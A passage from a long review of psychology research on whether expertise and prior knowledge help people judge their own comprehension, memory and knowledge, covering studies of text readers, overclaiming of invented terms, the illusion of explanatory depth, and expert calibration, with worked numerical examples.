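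The two groups made similar predictions on average and got similar scores. The students with the mixed excerpts had about the usual relative accuracy. Those with the related excerpts had significantly lower relative accuracy, which did not differ significantly from zero.

In the second experiment, 203 students read either six excerpts from a biology textbook or six texts on assorted topics, including volcanoes, antibiotics and monetary policy. The biology readers' relative accuracy averaged .09, again significantly lower than the other group's. They also found their texts harder, but the difference in accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for predictions and test scores. To make sure that the biology readers were not just mixing up the titles, the researchers had them rate each text right after reading it and again at the end. Their accuracy was about equally poor both times.

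Similarity had no detectable effect on absolute accuracy or bias in either experiment. Most students in every group were overconfident, unlike the baseball readers. So the extra confidence that helped knowledgeable readers judge their comprehension of the baseball texts might well have made judgments of these textbook excerpts less accurate.

These experiments suggest a simpler reason than self-classification for the poor predictions within each field in 1987. Sixteen paragraphs of introductory physics may be so similar that they are hard to keep apart in memory. But similarity alone does not explain why accuracy on the physics texts fell as students took more physics courses.

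It is also a problem for research on expertise generally, because testing experts in their own field requires texts from that field. An expert might find those texts easier to tell apart because she notices differences between topics that look similar to a beginner. The 2023 experiments did not measure expertise, so they can't show whether this happens, and the baseball results give no sign of it.

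### Volunteers who review health leaflets

Chadwick studied relative accuracy for a practical reason. British hospitals ask panels of volunteers to read draft patient leaflets and report whether the leaflets are understandable, which works only if people can tell what they have understood. In three studies with health texts, she found that readers' judgments were weakly related to their actual comprehension. Neither reading ability nor background knowledge reliably made the judgments more accurate.

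Chadwick's statistical method avoids some of the problems with the baseball data. She fitted one model to all the individual answers instead of calculating a separate, noisy correlation for each reader. The model estimated how much the chance of a correct answer rose with the reader's rating of the text, and whether it rose more steeply for readers with more knowledge. Her result still agrees with the baseball studies, which makes it less likely that they missed a large effect because they used so few texts per reader.

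Chadwick found that readers' judgments predicted their answers better when she asked about specific ideas in a text rather than about the text as a whole. This seems to have improved accuracy more than knowing more about the subject did.

### Children who knew soccer

A German study of schoolchildren found a clearer link between knowledge and accurate prediction. Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, compared soccer experts with novices in the third, fifth and seventh grades. Children counted as experts if they answered at least 8 of 13 soccer questions correctly. The researchers used the same story about a young player's important match in two experiments.

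In one experiment, 185 children predicted how much of a story they would recall. The researchers measured each child's error as a proportion of what the child then recalled. Average errors ranged from 14% to 30% in the expert groups and from 45% to 59% in the novice groups. Verbal aptitude had no significant effect on these errors, so general intelligence probably did not explain the experts' advantage.

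Dividing by recall exaggerates that advantage, because the experts recalled more. Multiplying each group's average error by its average recall gives a rough estimate of how many of the story's 36 ideas the predictions were off by, about 3.7 for the experts and 5.6 for the novices. By this estimate, the experts' errors were about a third smaller than the novices', whereas as percentages of recall they were less than half the size. The researchers also did not control for how well the children performed, which Griffin, Jee and Wiley later did.

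This matters even more for the children's other judgment. They filled in 20 blanks in a written version of the story and said whether they thought each answer was right. These were postdictions, since the children had already answered. Experts' judgments were correct for about 16.3 of their 20 answers and novices' for about 13.7, which looks like a clear advantage in self-knowledge.

But the soccer experts also filled in more blanks correctly, about 17.4 compared with 15.1. A child who called every answer right would have made one correct judgment for each correct answer. In both groups, this would have produced more correct judgments than the children actually made, and it would have given the experts nearly the same lead as their actual judgments did. Better answers could explain the entire difference between the groups, so this result is not good evidence that the experts were better at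 spotting their mistakes.

Schneider and colleagues also tested whether children noticed contradictions, as Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein had done with adults. In this experiment, 576 children heard the story twice while following a written copy. In one contradiction, the hero was a fast player early in the story and a slow one later. Children could score up to 3 points for detecting contradictions.

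| Grade | Experts' average score | Novices' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Seventh | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The experts noticed more of the contradictions at every age, even though readers needed no knowledge of soccer to spot some of them. Perhaps the experts followed the match with less effort and so had more attention left to check whether the story made sense. This supports the idea that knowledge gives readers more warnings when something is wrong, but even the seventh-grade experts missed more than half of the contradictions.

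### Mathematics and the reputation of school subjects

In 2002, two educational psychologists reported that college students who knew more mathematics performed better and monitored their performance more accurately. The accuracy of their monitoring was unrelated to their general ability or their belief in their own mathematical ability. In a second experiment, training students in strategies improved both performance and monitoring, but the benefit did not last a week.

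Performance and the accuracy of self-judgments rose together in both experiments, so some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may have come from higher scores. Both experiments are only indirect evidence about readers because they tested mathematics rather than reading comprehension.

People's beliefs about a subject can affect their confidence even when they are not experts in it. Zimmerman, Gerson and colleagues (2007), in *Physics is Harder than Psychology (Or Is It?)*, gave short texts on several subjects to students in junior high school, high school and college. In the first of two experiments, with 96 students, the college students were underconfident about physics and chemistry and overconfident about psychology. The younger students were also overconfident about psychology, but their confidence in the other subjects roughly matched their scores.

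Zimmerman and colleagues had measured confidence on a five-point scale, so they had to convert both confidence and test scores to standard scores before comparing them. "Overconfident" therefore meant that a student's confidence was higher, relative to the average, than her test score was, not that she expected more correct answers than she got. In the second experiment, with 83 students and ten texts, they also asked students how many questions they expected to answer correctly, and found a broadly similar pattern.

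Zimmerman and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation that students learn the reputations of subjects in school, such as that physics is hard and psychology is easy. A student who judges a physics text by the reputation of physics is taking a shortcut much like the one Glenberg and Epstein described, but it lowers her confidence instead of raising it. Zimmerman and colleagues did not measure how much each student knew about the subjects, so they can't say whether real knowledge of physics would have corrected the underconfidence or turned it into overconfidence.

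Beginners do not always overrate what they have learned. In *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (Withall, Mensink and Rapp, 2025), adults read a text of about 1,100 words on natural selection, a topic that many people have heard of and misunderstand. After reading, their confidence increased in line with how much they had learned. A warning that the topic was complex did not affect their confidence, but taking a test before reading and getting feedback on it brought their confidence closer to their knowledge.

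Withall and colleagues used college major to exclude people with expertise in natural selection from their first experiment, so their findings do not show whether experts would have done better. The benefit of feedback suggests one way they might have. Participants who received feedback learned, before reading, how much they knew about natural selection, and biologists have usually had many chances to learn this about themselves.

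## Learning new facts in a familiar field

The most knowledgeable readers in the baseball experiment may already have come across some of the material in the texts. To study new learning alone, researchers need facts that nobody could already know, and inventing them is the surest way to get them.

### Invented facts about football and cooking

*Exploring the relationship between prior knowledge and metacognitive monitoring accuracy* (Witherby, Carpenter and Smith, 2023) describes four experiments in which students took tests of how much they knew about American football and cooking, studied invented facts from those fields, and then answered questions about the facts. One invented fact was that a "claster" is a type of kitchen knife, and another was that the Tampa Bay Buccaneers' mascot was originally named Pirate Pete.

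In the first three experiments, students rated how likely they were to remember each fact on the test. Psychologists call such a prediction, made after studying an item but before the test, a judgment of learning. In the second and third experiments, students also rated their confidence in each answer after giving it.

Real facts would have given the knowledgeable students an unfair advantage. Suppose a football fan studies ten true facts and already knows five of them. She can confidently predict that she will get those five right, which will make her look good at judging her learning even if she can't tell which of the other five she has learned.

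The students who knew more about the field were worse at predicting which invented facts they would remember. But how much they knew was unrelated to how accurate their confidence was after answering. Glenberg and Epstein had found the same pattern with physics texts.

Witherby and colleagues traced the problem to facts that knowledgeable students had rated relatively low and then remembered. But the ratings were hard to interpret because students used the scale differently. According to Hu and colleagues, the lowest ratings from knowledgeable students were 50 or even 80 out of 100, while other students went as low as 0. Someone whose lowest rating is 80 presumably doesn't expect to forget anything. So in the fourth experiment, students instead predicted whether they would remember each fact. The knowledgeable students were more likely than the others to remember facts they had expected to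 forget.

An invented example shows how this lowers relative accuracy. Two students each study 20 facts and expect to remember ten of them.

| | Less knowledgeable student | More knowledgeable student |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers, of the 10 he or she expected to remember | 5 | 8 |
| Remembers, of the 10 he or she expected to forget | 2 | 6 |
| Total remembered | 7 | 14 |
| Gamma | .60 | .45 |

The more knowledgeable student remembers twice as many facts as the other student, including more of the ones she expected to remember, but she is worse at predicting which facts she will remember and which she will forget. She is also underconfident, because she expects to remember 10 facts and remembers 14.

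Underconfidence lowers relative accuracy only when people underestimate themselves mainly on the items that seem hardest. If the same student had remembered only four of the facts she expected to forget, she would still have been underconfident by two facts, but her gamma would have been .71, higher than the other student's. Rating every item ten points too low on a scale from 0 to 100 leaves gamma unchanged.

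The invented facts may have encouraged this. Several contradicted what a good cook would know. In one, confit was a way of searing meat quickly, when it is actually a slow way of cooking, usually in fat. In another, goulash, which is Hungarian, was the national dish of Turkey. A knowledgeable student might expect to forget a statement that sounds wrong, and then remember it because it surprised her. A student who knew nothing about goulash would not be surprised. If this explains part of the result, knowledge may do less harm when people learn true facts.

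### Overconfidence about the best-known subjects

An earlier study by Shanks and Serra (2014) came closer to supporting the common view that experts are overconfident. They asked students to rank ten academic subjects, such as chemistry, history and performing arts, by how well they knew them. The students then studied ten textbook facts from each subject and predicted their chance of remembering each one. They remembered more facts from the subjects they knew better, but their predictions increased by even more, so they were most overconfident about the subjects they knew best.

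Shanks and Serra concluded that students were relying too heavily on their familiarity with a subject. *Accuracy, Causes, and Consequences of Monitoring One's Own Learning and Memory*, a 2021 journal editorial, explains that later findings suggested people use cues to infer how well they have learned something, rather than observing it directly as researchers once assumed. Familiarity with the subject is a reasonable cue, because people do learn more easily in fields they know.

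This mistake seems to depend on how people study. In *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, a follow-up to that study, the researchers tried to remove it in four experiments with a total of 460 students. Explaining the mistake to students and asking them to avoid it made no difference. But students' overconfidence no longer increased with their knowledge when the researchers mixed the facts from all ten subjects in a random order, instead of presenting one subject at a time, or when each student studied only one subject. The researchers suggest that studying several facts from the same subject in a row may make the facts feel easier to learn, and acknowledge that this pattern of overconfidence may be very rare outside such experiments.

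In the follow-up, predictions depended slightly less on familiarity when the subjects were mixed. Alternating physics and music texts may therefore have weakened students' tendency to judge each text by their expertise in its field, rather than encouraging it as Glenberg and Epstein had suspected.

Across the follow-up experiments, students expected to remember about half of the facts but remembered about a quarter. People tend to be overconfident on hard tests, so these results do not show that knowledge would cause overconfidence on an easier test.

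Familiarity was unrelated to relative accuracy in all four experiments. This seems to conflict with the football and cooking results, but these four experiments used real facts. Students may have already known some of the facts from their best subjects, which would have made their memory for those subjects easier to predict.

Missing data may also have hidden a small disadvantage in the best-known subjects. Gamma can't be calculated for a student who remembers none of the facts from a subject, and the researchers counted such cases as zero. With so many facts forgotten, this probably happened most often in the least-known subjects, which would have lowered average accuracy there and made the best-known subjects look better by comparison. When the researchers reanalysed Shanks and Serra's first experiment with missing cases counted as zero, students appeared to judge their learning better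 in subjects they knew well. None of the four new experiments repeated that result.

### Age, actors and recognition tests

In *What you know can hurt you* (2011), Toth, Daniels and Solinger studied the effects of age and prior knowledge. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* lists it among studies in which older adults, under certain conditions, were worse than younger adults at predicting what they would remember. Older people have had more time to acquire knowledge, so a difference between age groups could come from knowledge as well as from ageing.

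Ten years later, two of the same researchers found that prior knowledge helped people judge their own learning. In *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory and Metamemory for Famous Names and Faces* (Toth and Daniels, 2021), 66 participants in the first experiment and 56 in the second studied the names or faces of actors who were famous in the 1960s or the 2000s. Participants knew the 2000s actors better, and their judgments of learning were more accurate for those actors.

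Both experiments tested recognition. Participants saw a name or face and reported whether they recollected studying it, found it merely familiar, or had no memory of it. Their judgments of learning predicted recollection but not mere familiarity. The result may therefore depend on what researchers count as remembering. In an experiment on ageing described in the review, older and younger adults were equally accurate when the researchers counted both recollected and familiar words as remembered, but older adults were less accurate when only recollected words counted.

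### People who remember more

Many earlier studies found that good learners were also good at judging their learning. Hu and colleagues argue that this result is misleading because the studies used recognition tests, on which people could guess.

Suppose a test covers 100 facts, with four options for each question. Someone who has learned 20 of the facts and guesses the rest will get about 20 more right by luck, so about half of her correct answers will be on facts she hasn't learned. Someone who has learned 80 will get about five more right by luck, or about 6% of his 85 correct answers. Even if both know exactly which facts they have learned, luck will make her predictions look much worse than his. On a recall test, people rarely guess correctly because they have to produce the answer themselves.

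Glenberg and Epstein used true-or-false questions, which are even easier to guess. Guessing should have made the predictions of the students who knew the least physics look less accurate, yet those students' predictions were the most accurate. Guessing therefore can't explain why accuracy fell as students took more physics courses, and it may have hidden part of the decline.

Hu and colleagues combined 43 results from 13 studies using recall tests, covering 2,406 people. People who remembered more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. The average correlation between memory performance and prediction accuracy was -.10 (95% confidence interval -.15 to -.05), and 31 of the 43 results were negative. Memory performance therefore accounts for about 1% of the differences in prediction accuracy.

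Hu and colleagues use "expert learners" to mean the people who remembered the most pictures or words, not experts in a field. In their own two experiments, they tried to exclude prior knowledge. They taught Swahili words to Chinese speakers who had never studied Swahili, and when they also tested memory for paintings, they replaced the artists' names with common Chinese names in case someone recognised the originals.

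The first of these experiments had 102 participants with usable data. Each studied 20 Swahili words with their Chinese translations, predicted whether they would remember each one, and took a recall test a minute after the last word. Participants who remembered more words tended to predict less accurately which ones they would remember (r = -.28).

That correlation uses the same test results twice, to measure both memory and the accuracy of the predictions. To avoid this, the researchers also compared the predictions' accuracy with scores on the separate test about paintings. The correlation was similar, at -.23, though with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about -.41 to -.04.

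The second experiment, which the researchers preregistered, had 481 participants, 30 words and a rating scale from 0 to 100. The correlation was -.27. The researchers estimated that someone who remembered ten percentage points more of the words had a gamma about .04 lower. These effects are larger than the average across the earlier studies, but both experiments used similar words and Chinese participants, so the earlier average is probably a better guide to other situations.

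In the second experiment, the quarter of participants who remembered the fewest words overestimated their scores by 32 percentage points on average, while the top quarter underestimated theirs by 13. Weaker learners nonetheless tended to be better at ranking the words. Both gaps are probably exaggerated, because good or bad luck on the test helped put some people in the top or bottom quarter.

### Why good learners rank items less well

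Hu and colleagues used the data from the 13 earlier studies to test possible explanations. One was that good learners give nearly every item a high rating, which makes the items hard to rank. But people who remembered more used about as wide a range of ratings as everyone else.

The researchers then divided each person's items into thirds by rating. Good learners remembered more items in both the top and bottom thirds. Remembering more of the top third improved their relative accuracy, but remembering more of the bottom third reduced it more. Both new experiments gave the same result, which matches what Witherby and colleagues found with football and cooking.

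This analysis shows where the loss of accuracy comes from, but not why good learners misjudge the items that seem hard. Gamma depends on how many high-rated and low-rated items a person remembers, so these two numbers necessarily account for most of the differences in gamma. In the experiment with yes-or-no predictions, they determine it completely. Hu and colleagues suggest that good learners may concentrate on learning an item and pay less attention to how well they are learning it, but have not tested this directly.

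### From single facts to whole texts

According to the follow-up to Shanks and Serra's study, there is no obvious reason why expertise should affect judgments of memory and comprehension differently. The baseball experiment only partly supports treating them alike. Its correlation of about -.07 between knowledge and relative accuracy is close to Hu and colleagues' average of -.10, though the experiment was too small to distinguish either figure from zero. But the readers who knew more about baseball were less underconfident than the others, while the people who remembered the most Swahili words were the most underconfident.

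People judging their comprehension can also make a kind of error that these memory experiments did not measure. Someone studying a Swahili word can see the correct translation and only has to predict whether she will remember it. Someone reading a physics text may misunderstand an explanation and then remember her mistaken version perfectly. She would be right to be confident in her memory but not in her understanding. The experiments with word pairs or invented facts give no evidence that experts underestimate how well they have understood a text.

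The memory experiments do show that knowledgeable people can have low relative accuracy without being overconfident. When checking a text, a reader who underestimates how well she has understood the hard passages may waste time rereading them, but one who overestimates it may leave a mistake uncorrected. Hu and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may help good learners by leading them to put more effort into difficult material.

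## Explaining one's own subject and claiming to know terms that do not exist

Explaining a subject is harder than remembering facts about it. Someone who believes she understands how a zipper works may discover, while writing an explanation, that she doesn't know what the slider does to the teeth.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil tested this kind of surprise in a 2002 experiment. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and then rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after writing the explanations. Psychologists call this initial overestimation the illusion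 of explanatory depth. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

Researchers usually measure overestimation by how far people's self-ratings drop after they try to explain a subject. This measure resembles confidence bias, except that it compares the first self-rating with a second one instead of a test score. The second rating is a reasonable substitute because people generally judge themselves more accurately after trying a task than before. But the measure ignores whether the explanation is correct, so a person who writes a fluent but wrong explanation and keeps her rating at 6 counts as having judged herself accurately.

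Fisher and Keil (2016) used this method in *The Curse of Expertise* to study whether people can tell how well they can explain topics they know. They distinguished passive expertise, or familiarity with a topic, from formal expertise, which comes from concentrated study and which they identified by college major. In general, people who knew more about a topic were more confident that they could explain it, and writing the explanation showed them they had been too confident.

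Education had opposite effects on accuracy for the two kinds of expertise. More educated participants judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated how much they could explain about topics from their own majors. Gaviria and Corredor give Wi-Fi and birth control devices as examples of the familiar topics, and the laws of thermodynamics and object-oriented programming as examples of topics from participants' majors.

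Graduates misjudged the subjects they had studied most. A general habit of boasting can't explain this, since they were accurate about Wi-Fi. The rating scale could be part of the reason. A physics graduate who gives herself a 6 for thermodynamics and a 3 for Wi-Fi can drop five points on thermodynamics but only two on Wi-Fi. She may also hold her explanation of thermodynamics to a higher standard, because she knows what a complete one would include. If her ratings end up at 5 for thermodynamics and 3 for Wi-Fi, she has overestimated only her understanding of thermodynamics, but she still rates it higher than her understanding of Wi-Fi.

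### Detail that people no longer remember

Fisher and Keil tested a possible reason in a third experiment and concluded that graduates fail to recognise how much detail they have forgotten. A graduate who could once work through the second law of thermodynamics remembers understanding it and mistakes that memory for the ability to explain it now. She has no such memory about Wi-Fi because she never mastered how it works.

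The explanation that people fail to notice their own forgetting differs from Glenberg and Epstein's idea that people judge how well they understand a text by their standing in the field. A physicist who goes by her standing should overrate her grasp of any topic in physics, including ones she never studied, while one who hasn't noticed her own forgetting should overrate only what she used to know.

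Keil has since applied the idea to working scientists. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that a researcher usually understands her own analysis reasonably well when she submits a paper, but after months or years on other projects may remember little more than the conclusion. Rereading her notes may not help, because they are so abbreviated that they can strengthen her feeling of understanding without restoring the understanding itself. This is plausible, but they do not test it in the essay.

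Gaviria and Corredor's own experiment provides some indirect evidence. They asked 255 Colombian college students to rate how well they understood the causes of eight events in recent Colombian history, such as the creation of the FARC guerrilla movement. Each student then explained one of the events and rated their understanding of it again. Ratings fell by 0.99 points on average, ranging from 0.52 to 1.57 depending on the event. The drop was about half a point smaller among students who had taken or were taking a university course on Colombian history.

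Here, the students with more formal study were the more accurate ones. This may differ from Fisher and Keil's result because the students had less time to forget what they learned. They were 21 on average and none were majoring in history, so most had probably taken the course within the previous few years. If forgetting is what makes graduates overconfident, recent students should do better than people who graduated long ago. However, the researchers did not record how recent the courses were, and this was an exploratory analysis of students who may have chosen history because they already knew some.

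They designed the experiment to test another explanation, that people overrate their knowledge of subjects they feel they ought to know. A graduate presumably feels this about her major and not about Wi-Fi. Their earlier experiments had supported the idea, but this one found no significant effect. It was a weak test, because the topics meant to seem important to know scored only half a point higher than the others (4.76 vs. 4.26 on a seven-point scale).

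### Feeling like an expert

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning studied overclaiming, which means claiming to know things that do not exist. They made up the term "pre-rated stock", for example, so anyone who claimed to know it could not have forgotten what it meant. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, counts 570 participants across their five studies.

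*Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one study in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity," and three were invented, "pre-rated stocks," "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit." The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

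In one of the group's finance studies, 91% of respondents claimed some knowledge of at least one invented term, and 60% claimed some knowledge of all three (Atir and Dunning, Harvard Business Review, 2024). These figures include people who said a term sounded only slightly familiar, which is a much smaller mistake than claiming to be able to explain it.

People who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology in particular, and Fradera reports that this pattern held after the researchers controlled for general confidence. The overclaiming did not seem to come from a wish to look clever. When the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms were fake, people became more cautious overall, as Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* notes, but those who felt expert still overclaimed more than the rest.

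To test whether feeling knowledgeable leads people to claim knowledge of things that do not exist, the researchers randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz on famous US cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz made people feel they knew more about US geography, and they then claimed more knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. All three groups recognised real places such as Philadelphia. The easy quiz probably taught people little, so feeling more expert is the likely reason they claimed more knowledge.

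Some of these claims draw on real memories. There is a real Cashmere in the neighbouring state of Washington, and someone who has driven through it might reasonably say the name is familiar. People who know a field well remember more of these near matches, which could make them look worse on this task than they are.

Fradera's title calls the people who overclaimed "experts." The studies had found that people who felt like experts overclaimed, whatever they actually knew.

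### Being one

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) later examined the effect of real knowledge in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* They pooled 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. They also manipulated expertise in an experiment, and the results supported the same conclusion.

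Practising doctors were less likely than pre-medical students to claim to know a fictional drug, "mebamectin," or a fictional condition, "acute diatresia." Professors of developmental psychology also claimed less knowledge of invented psychological terms than their undergraduates did.

Knowledge gave modest protection against claiming to know nonexistent terms, and Atir and Dunning write in Harvard Business Review that this protection is small compared with the effect of feeling like an expert. Malina (2025), in *WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, reports that about 39% of physicians in one study claimed to know at least one medical term that did not exist. Knowledge helped most among people who considered themselves experts, who were also at the greatest risk of making such claims.

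Because the two influences pull in opposite directions, a study that measures only one of them can mislead. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each extra point of felt expertise raises the rate of false claims by 6 percentage points, while each extra point on a knowledge test lowers it by 2. If people feel half a point more expert for every point they gain on the test, then:

change in false claims = -2 + (0.5 × 6) = +1 percentage point per point of knowledge

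A researcher who had only the test scores would conclude that knowledge causes overclaiming, even though it prevents some. If people felt only a quarter of a point more expert for each point on the test, the same calculation would give -0.5, and knowledge would appear to reduce overclaiming. The doctors presumably felt more expert than the pre-medical students and still overclaimed less, so in that comparison the benefit of knowledge seems to have outweighed the effect of feeling more expert.

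Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judged the terms more automatically, and that more automatic judgments were associated with less false familiarity. People who knew less were more likely to deliberate, and may have reasoned their way into thinking that they knew a term. This seems to conflict with Gaviria and Corredor's finding that students who did better on a test of reflective thinking overestimated their explanations less. Deliberation may help more with explanations than with recognising terms. A doctor either recognises the name of a drug or she doesn't, but she has to go through the steps of an explanation to find a gap in it.

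### The effect of a first course

Taking an introductory course seems to make people more likely, not less, to claim knowledge of terms that do not exist. In *Learning more than you can know*, Atir and Dunning found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms than students from a control class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. A class on psychology and law had the same effect, and its students were still overclaiming more two years later.

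Students choose their classes, so the researchers also ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or another topic. The GPS trainees claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training did not cover, even after the researchers controlled for test performance.

Atir and Dunning give two reasons why training can lead people to claim they know terms that do not exist. Training makes people feel more expert, and it teaches them enough about the subject to find a plausible meaning for a term they have never met. Someone who has just learned what fixed rates and deductions are can easily work out what a "fixed-rate deduction" would be.

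Together with the results for doctors and professors, this suggests that false claims increase after a first course and decrease with long experience. None of these studies followed people from one stage to the other, so the turning point, if there is one, is unknown. But many of the physics and music students in the 1987 study had taken only two or three courses in a field, so they were closer in experience to Atir and Dunning's trainees than to the doctors.

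### Felt expertise and the familiarity explanation

The overclaiming studies support part of Glenberg and Epstein's domain familiarity hypothesis. Feeling familiar with a subject makes people more confident about particular things in it, and the geography quiz shows that the feeling alone can do this. In a 2025 paper by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, people claimed more knowledge of invented concepts when these appeared among familiar concepts than among unfamiliar ones. Recognising the real concepts led people to infer that they knew the topic, and therefore the invented concepts too.

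But the feeling of being knowledgeable is what raises confidence, and Glenberg and Epstein measured neither that feeling nor actual knowledge. They counted courses, which probably increase both. Even if standing in the field did distort their physics students' judgments, the students' knowledge of physics may have reduced the distortion.

Overclaiming is also a form of overconfidence, while the 1987 result was about relative accuracy, which does not change if confidence rises equally on every text. Feeling like a physicist could explain why accuracy fell with more courses only if it raised students' confidence most on the texts they understood least. The geography experiment comes closest to showing something like this, since the easy quiz increased false claims about invented places while people in every group recognised the real ones. But nearly everyone recognises Philadelphia, so claims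 about the real places had little room to rise.

None of these participants had to understand a new text. A doctor who says she has never heard of "acute diatresia" has noticed an unknown word, but she will probably know every word in a badly reasoned article about blood pressure. Whether she notices that its conclusion doesn't follow depends on how she connects its sentences, as it did for the students who missed contradictions in plain English. The graduates who explained thermodynamics worked from memory, whereas a reader has the explanation in front of her. She can follow it without remembering the details, but she may not notice an error in one she has forgotten.

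## Professionals tested on facts in their own field

To spot a fictional drug, a doctor only has to notice that she has never seen its name before. Judging whether she knows a real fact is harder, because she may have a wrong answer in mind. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) tested whether experts can tell when their answers are wrong. Experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment answered questions about the field, then rated their confidence in each answer (a "postdiction").

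Dinerstein (2024) quotes one question from each field in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, an article for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. The climate question was whether the average air temperature has risen by about 3.1 °C in the past 100 years. The statistics question was whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. Both statements are false. In the investment question, someone buys $1,000 worth of stock with $500 of her own money and $500 borrowed, then sells after the price has halved. She has nothing left, because she owes the lender the $500 from the sale.

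The experts qualified by their title or degree, and the researchers found the nonexperts online. Overall, the experts were less overconfident than the nonexperts and more confident in their correct answers. But they were as confident in their wrong answers as the nonexperts were in theirs, and sometimes more so. Both groups scored low on Murphy's resolution, a measure of relative accuracy. According to Dinerstein, the results were similar when Han and Dunning defined expertise by years of experience instead.

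### How experts can be less overconfident but surer of their mistakes

An invented example shows how these findings can be compatible, though they seem to conflict. An expert and a novice each answer 100 two-choice questions. They rate every answer as either certain (100% confidence) or a guess (50%), which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | 81 | 36 |
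| Right but guessing | 9 | 24 |
| Wrong but certain | 7 | 20 |
| Wrong and guessing | 3 | 20 |
| Average confidence when right | 95% | 80% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 85% | 75% |
| Average confidence overall | 94% | 78% |
| Confidence bias | +4 | +18 |

The expert is much less overconfident than the novice, although she is surer of her mistakes. The reason is that she makes so few of them. Confidence in wrong answers pushes the bias up, and doubt about right answers pulls it down:

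confidence bias = (share wrong × confidence when wrong) - (share right × doubt when right)

This is (0.1 × 85) - (0.9 × 5) = +4 for the expert and (0.4 × 75) - (0.6 × 20) = +18 for the novice. *The Overconfidence Game*, an article by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the study, also says the real experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right and were rightly confident about them.

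Whether the expert's self-knowledge is good enough depends on who is using it. A client can usually rely on her when she says she is certain, because only 7 of her 88 certain answers are wrong (8%), compared with 20 of the novice's 56 (36%). But if each of them looks up every answer they guessed, the novice finds half of his mistakes, while the expert finds only three of her ten. Her doubts are therefore a worse guide to her own mistakes, although she still ends up with fewer errors than he does.

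### What low resolution means

Murphy's resolution score is harder to interpret. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) explains that Murphy, a meteorologist, designed it for repeated forecasts of the same event, such as rain. To calculate it, researchers group a person's answers by the confidence she gave them and find the share correct in each group. They subtract her overall share correct from each group's share, square the differences, and average them over all the answers. The score is zero if she does equally well at every level of confidence.

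The expert in the example is right on about 92% of her certain answers and 75% of her guesses, and on 90% overall. Her resolution is therefore:

0.88 × (0.92 - 0.90)² + 0.12 × (0.75 - 0.90)² = about 0.003

The novice's score is about 0.002, so the two do almost equally poorly on this measure. But the highest possible score is the share of answers that are right multiplied by the share that are wrong, which is 0.09 for the expert and 0.24 for the novice. The expert's maximum is lower because someone who is nearly always right has little variation to predict. Gamma is very different for the two, at .59 for the expert and .20 for the novice. Out of 100 untied pairs of one right and one wrong answer, she ranks about 79 correctly and he ranks about 60.

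Experts may therefore be better than nonexperts at telling their right answers from their wrong ones even if both groups have similar scores on Murphy's resolution. This limitation of the measure doesn't affect the finding about confidence in errors, which is based on a direct comparison of average confidence.

### Harder questions and overconfidence

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked in a 1977 paper whether people who know more also know more about how much they know. They describe the experiments in a 1976 review with Phillips. They measured absolute accuracy, so a person was well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers she gave with 80% confidence were right.

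In one experiment, 50 graduate students in psychology answered two-choice general knowledge questions. It was clear that the students who knew the most were underconfident on the easiest questions and those who knew the least were overconfident on the hardest. To check that this didn't come from splitting one long test into easy and hard questions afterwards, the researchers gave 50 hard questions to 48 new people and 50 easy questions to 45 others. The results were essentially the same. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy describe this as a general pattern in which people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

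People's confidence changes too little when the difficulty of the questions changes. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that average confidence ranged from 65% to 86%, while the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%. The two were closely related (r = .91), but when people got 10 percentage points fewer questions right, their confidence fell by only about four points.

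The same questions are easier for experts than for novices, so a fair comparison has to allow for difficulty. Suppose the expert in the example takes a harder test and gets only 60 questions right, as the novice did on the original test. If her confidence falls by about 13 points, as the 16 experiments would suggest, it will average 81%. Her bias will then be +21, slightly worse than the novice's +18.

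Dinerstein reports a similar change in the real data. When Han and Dunning accounted for the difficulty of the questions, the experts lost their advantage in calibration and showed "greater overconfidence than citizens."

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had matched difficulty in a different way, by comparing people with themselves. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% of each set right, so the two sets were equally difficult for them. The researchers found no difference in calibration, although having thought more about psychology might have helped the students recognize the limits of their knowledge of it.

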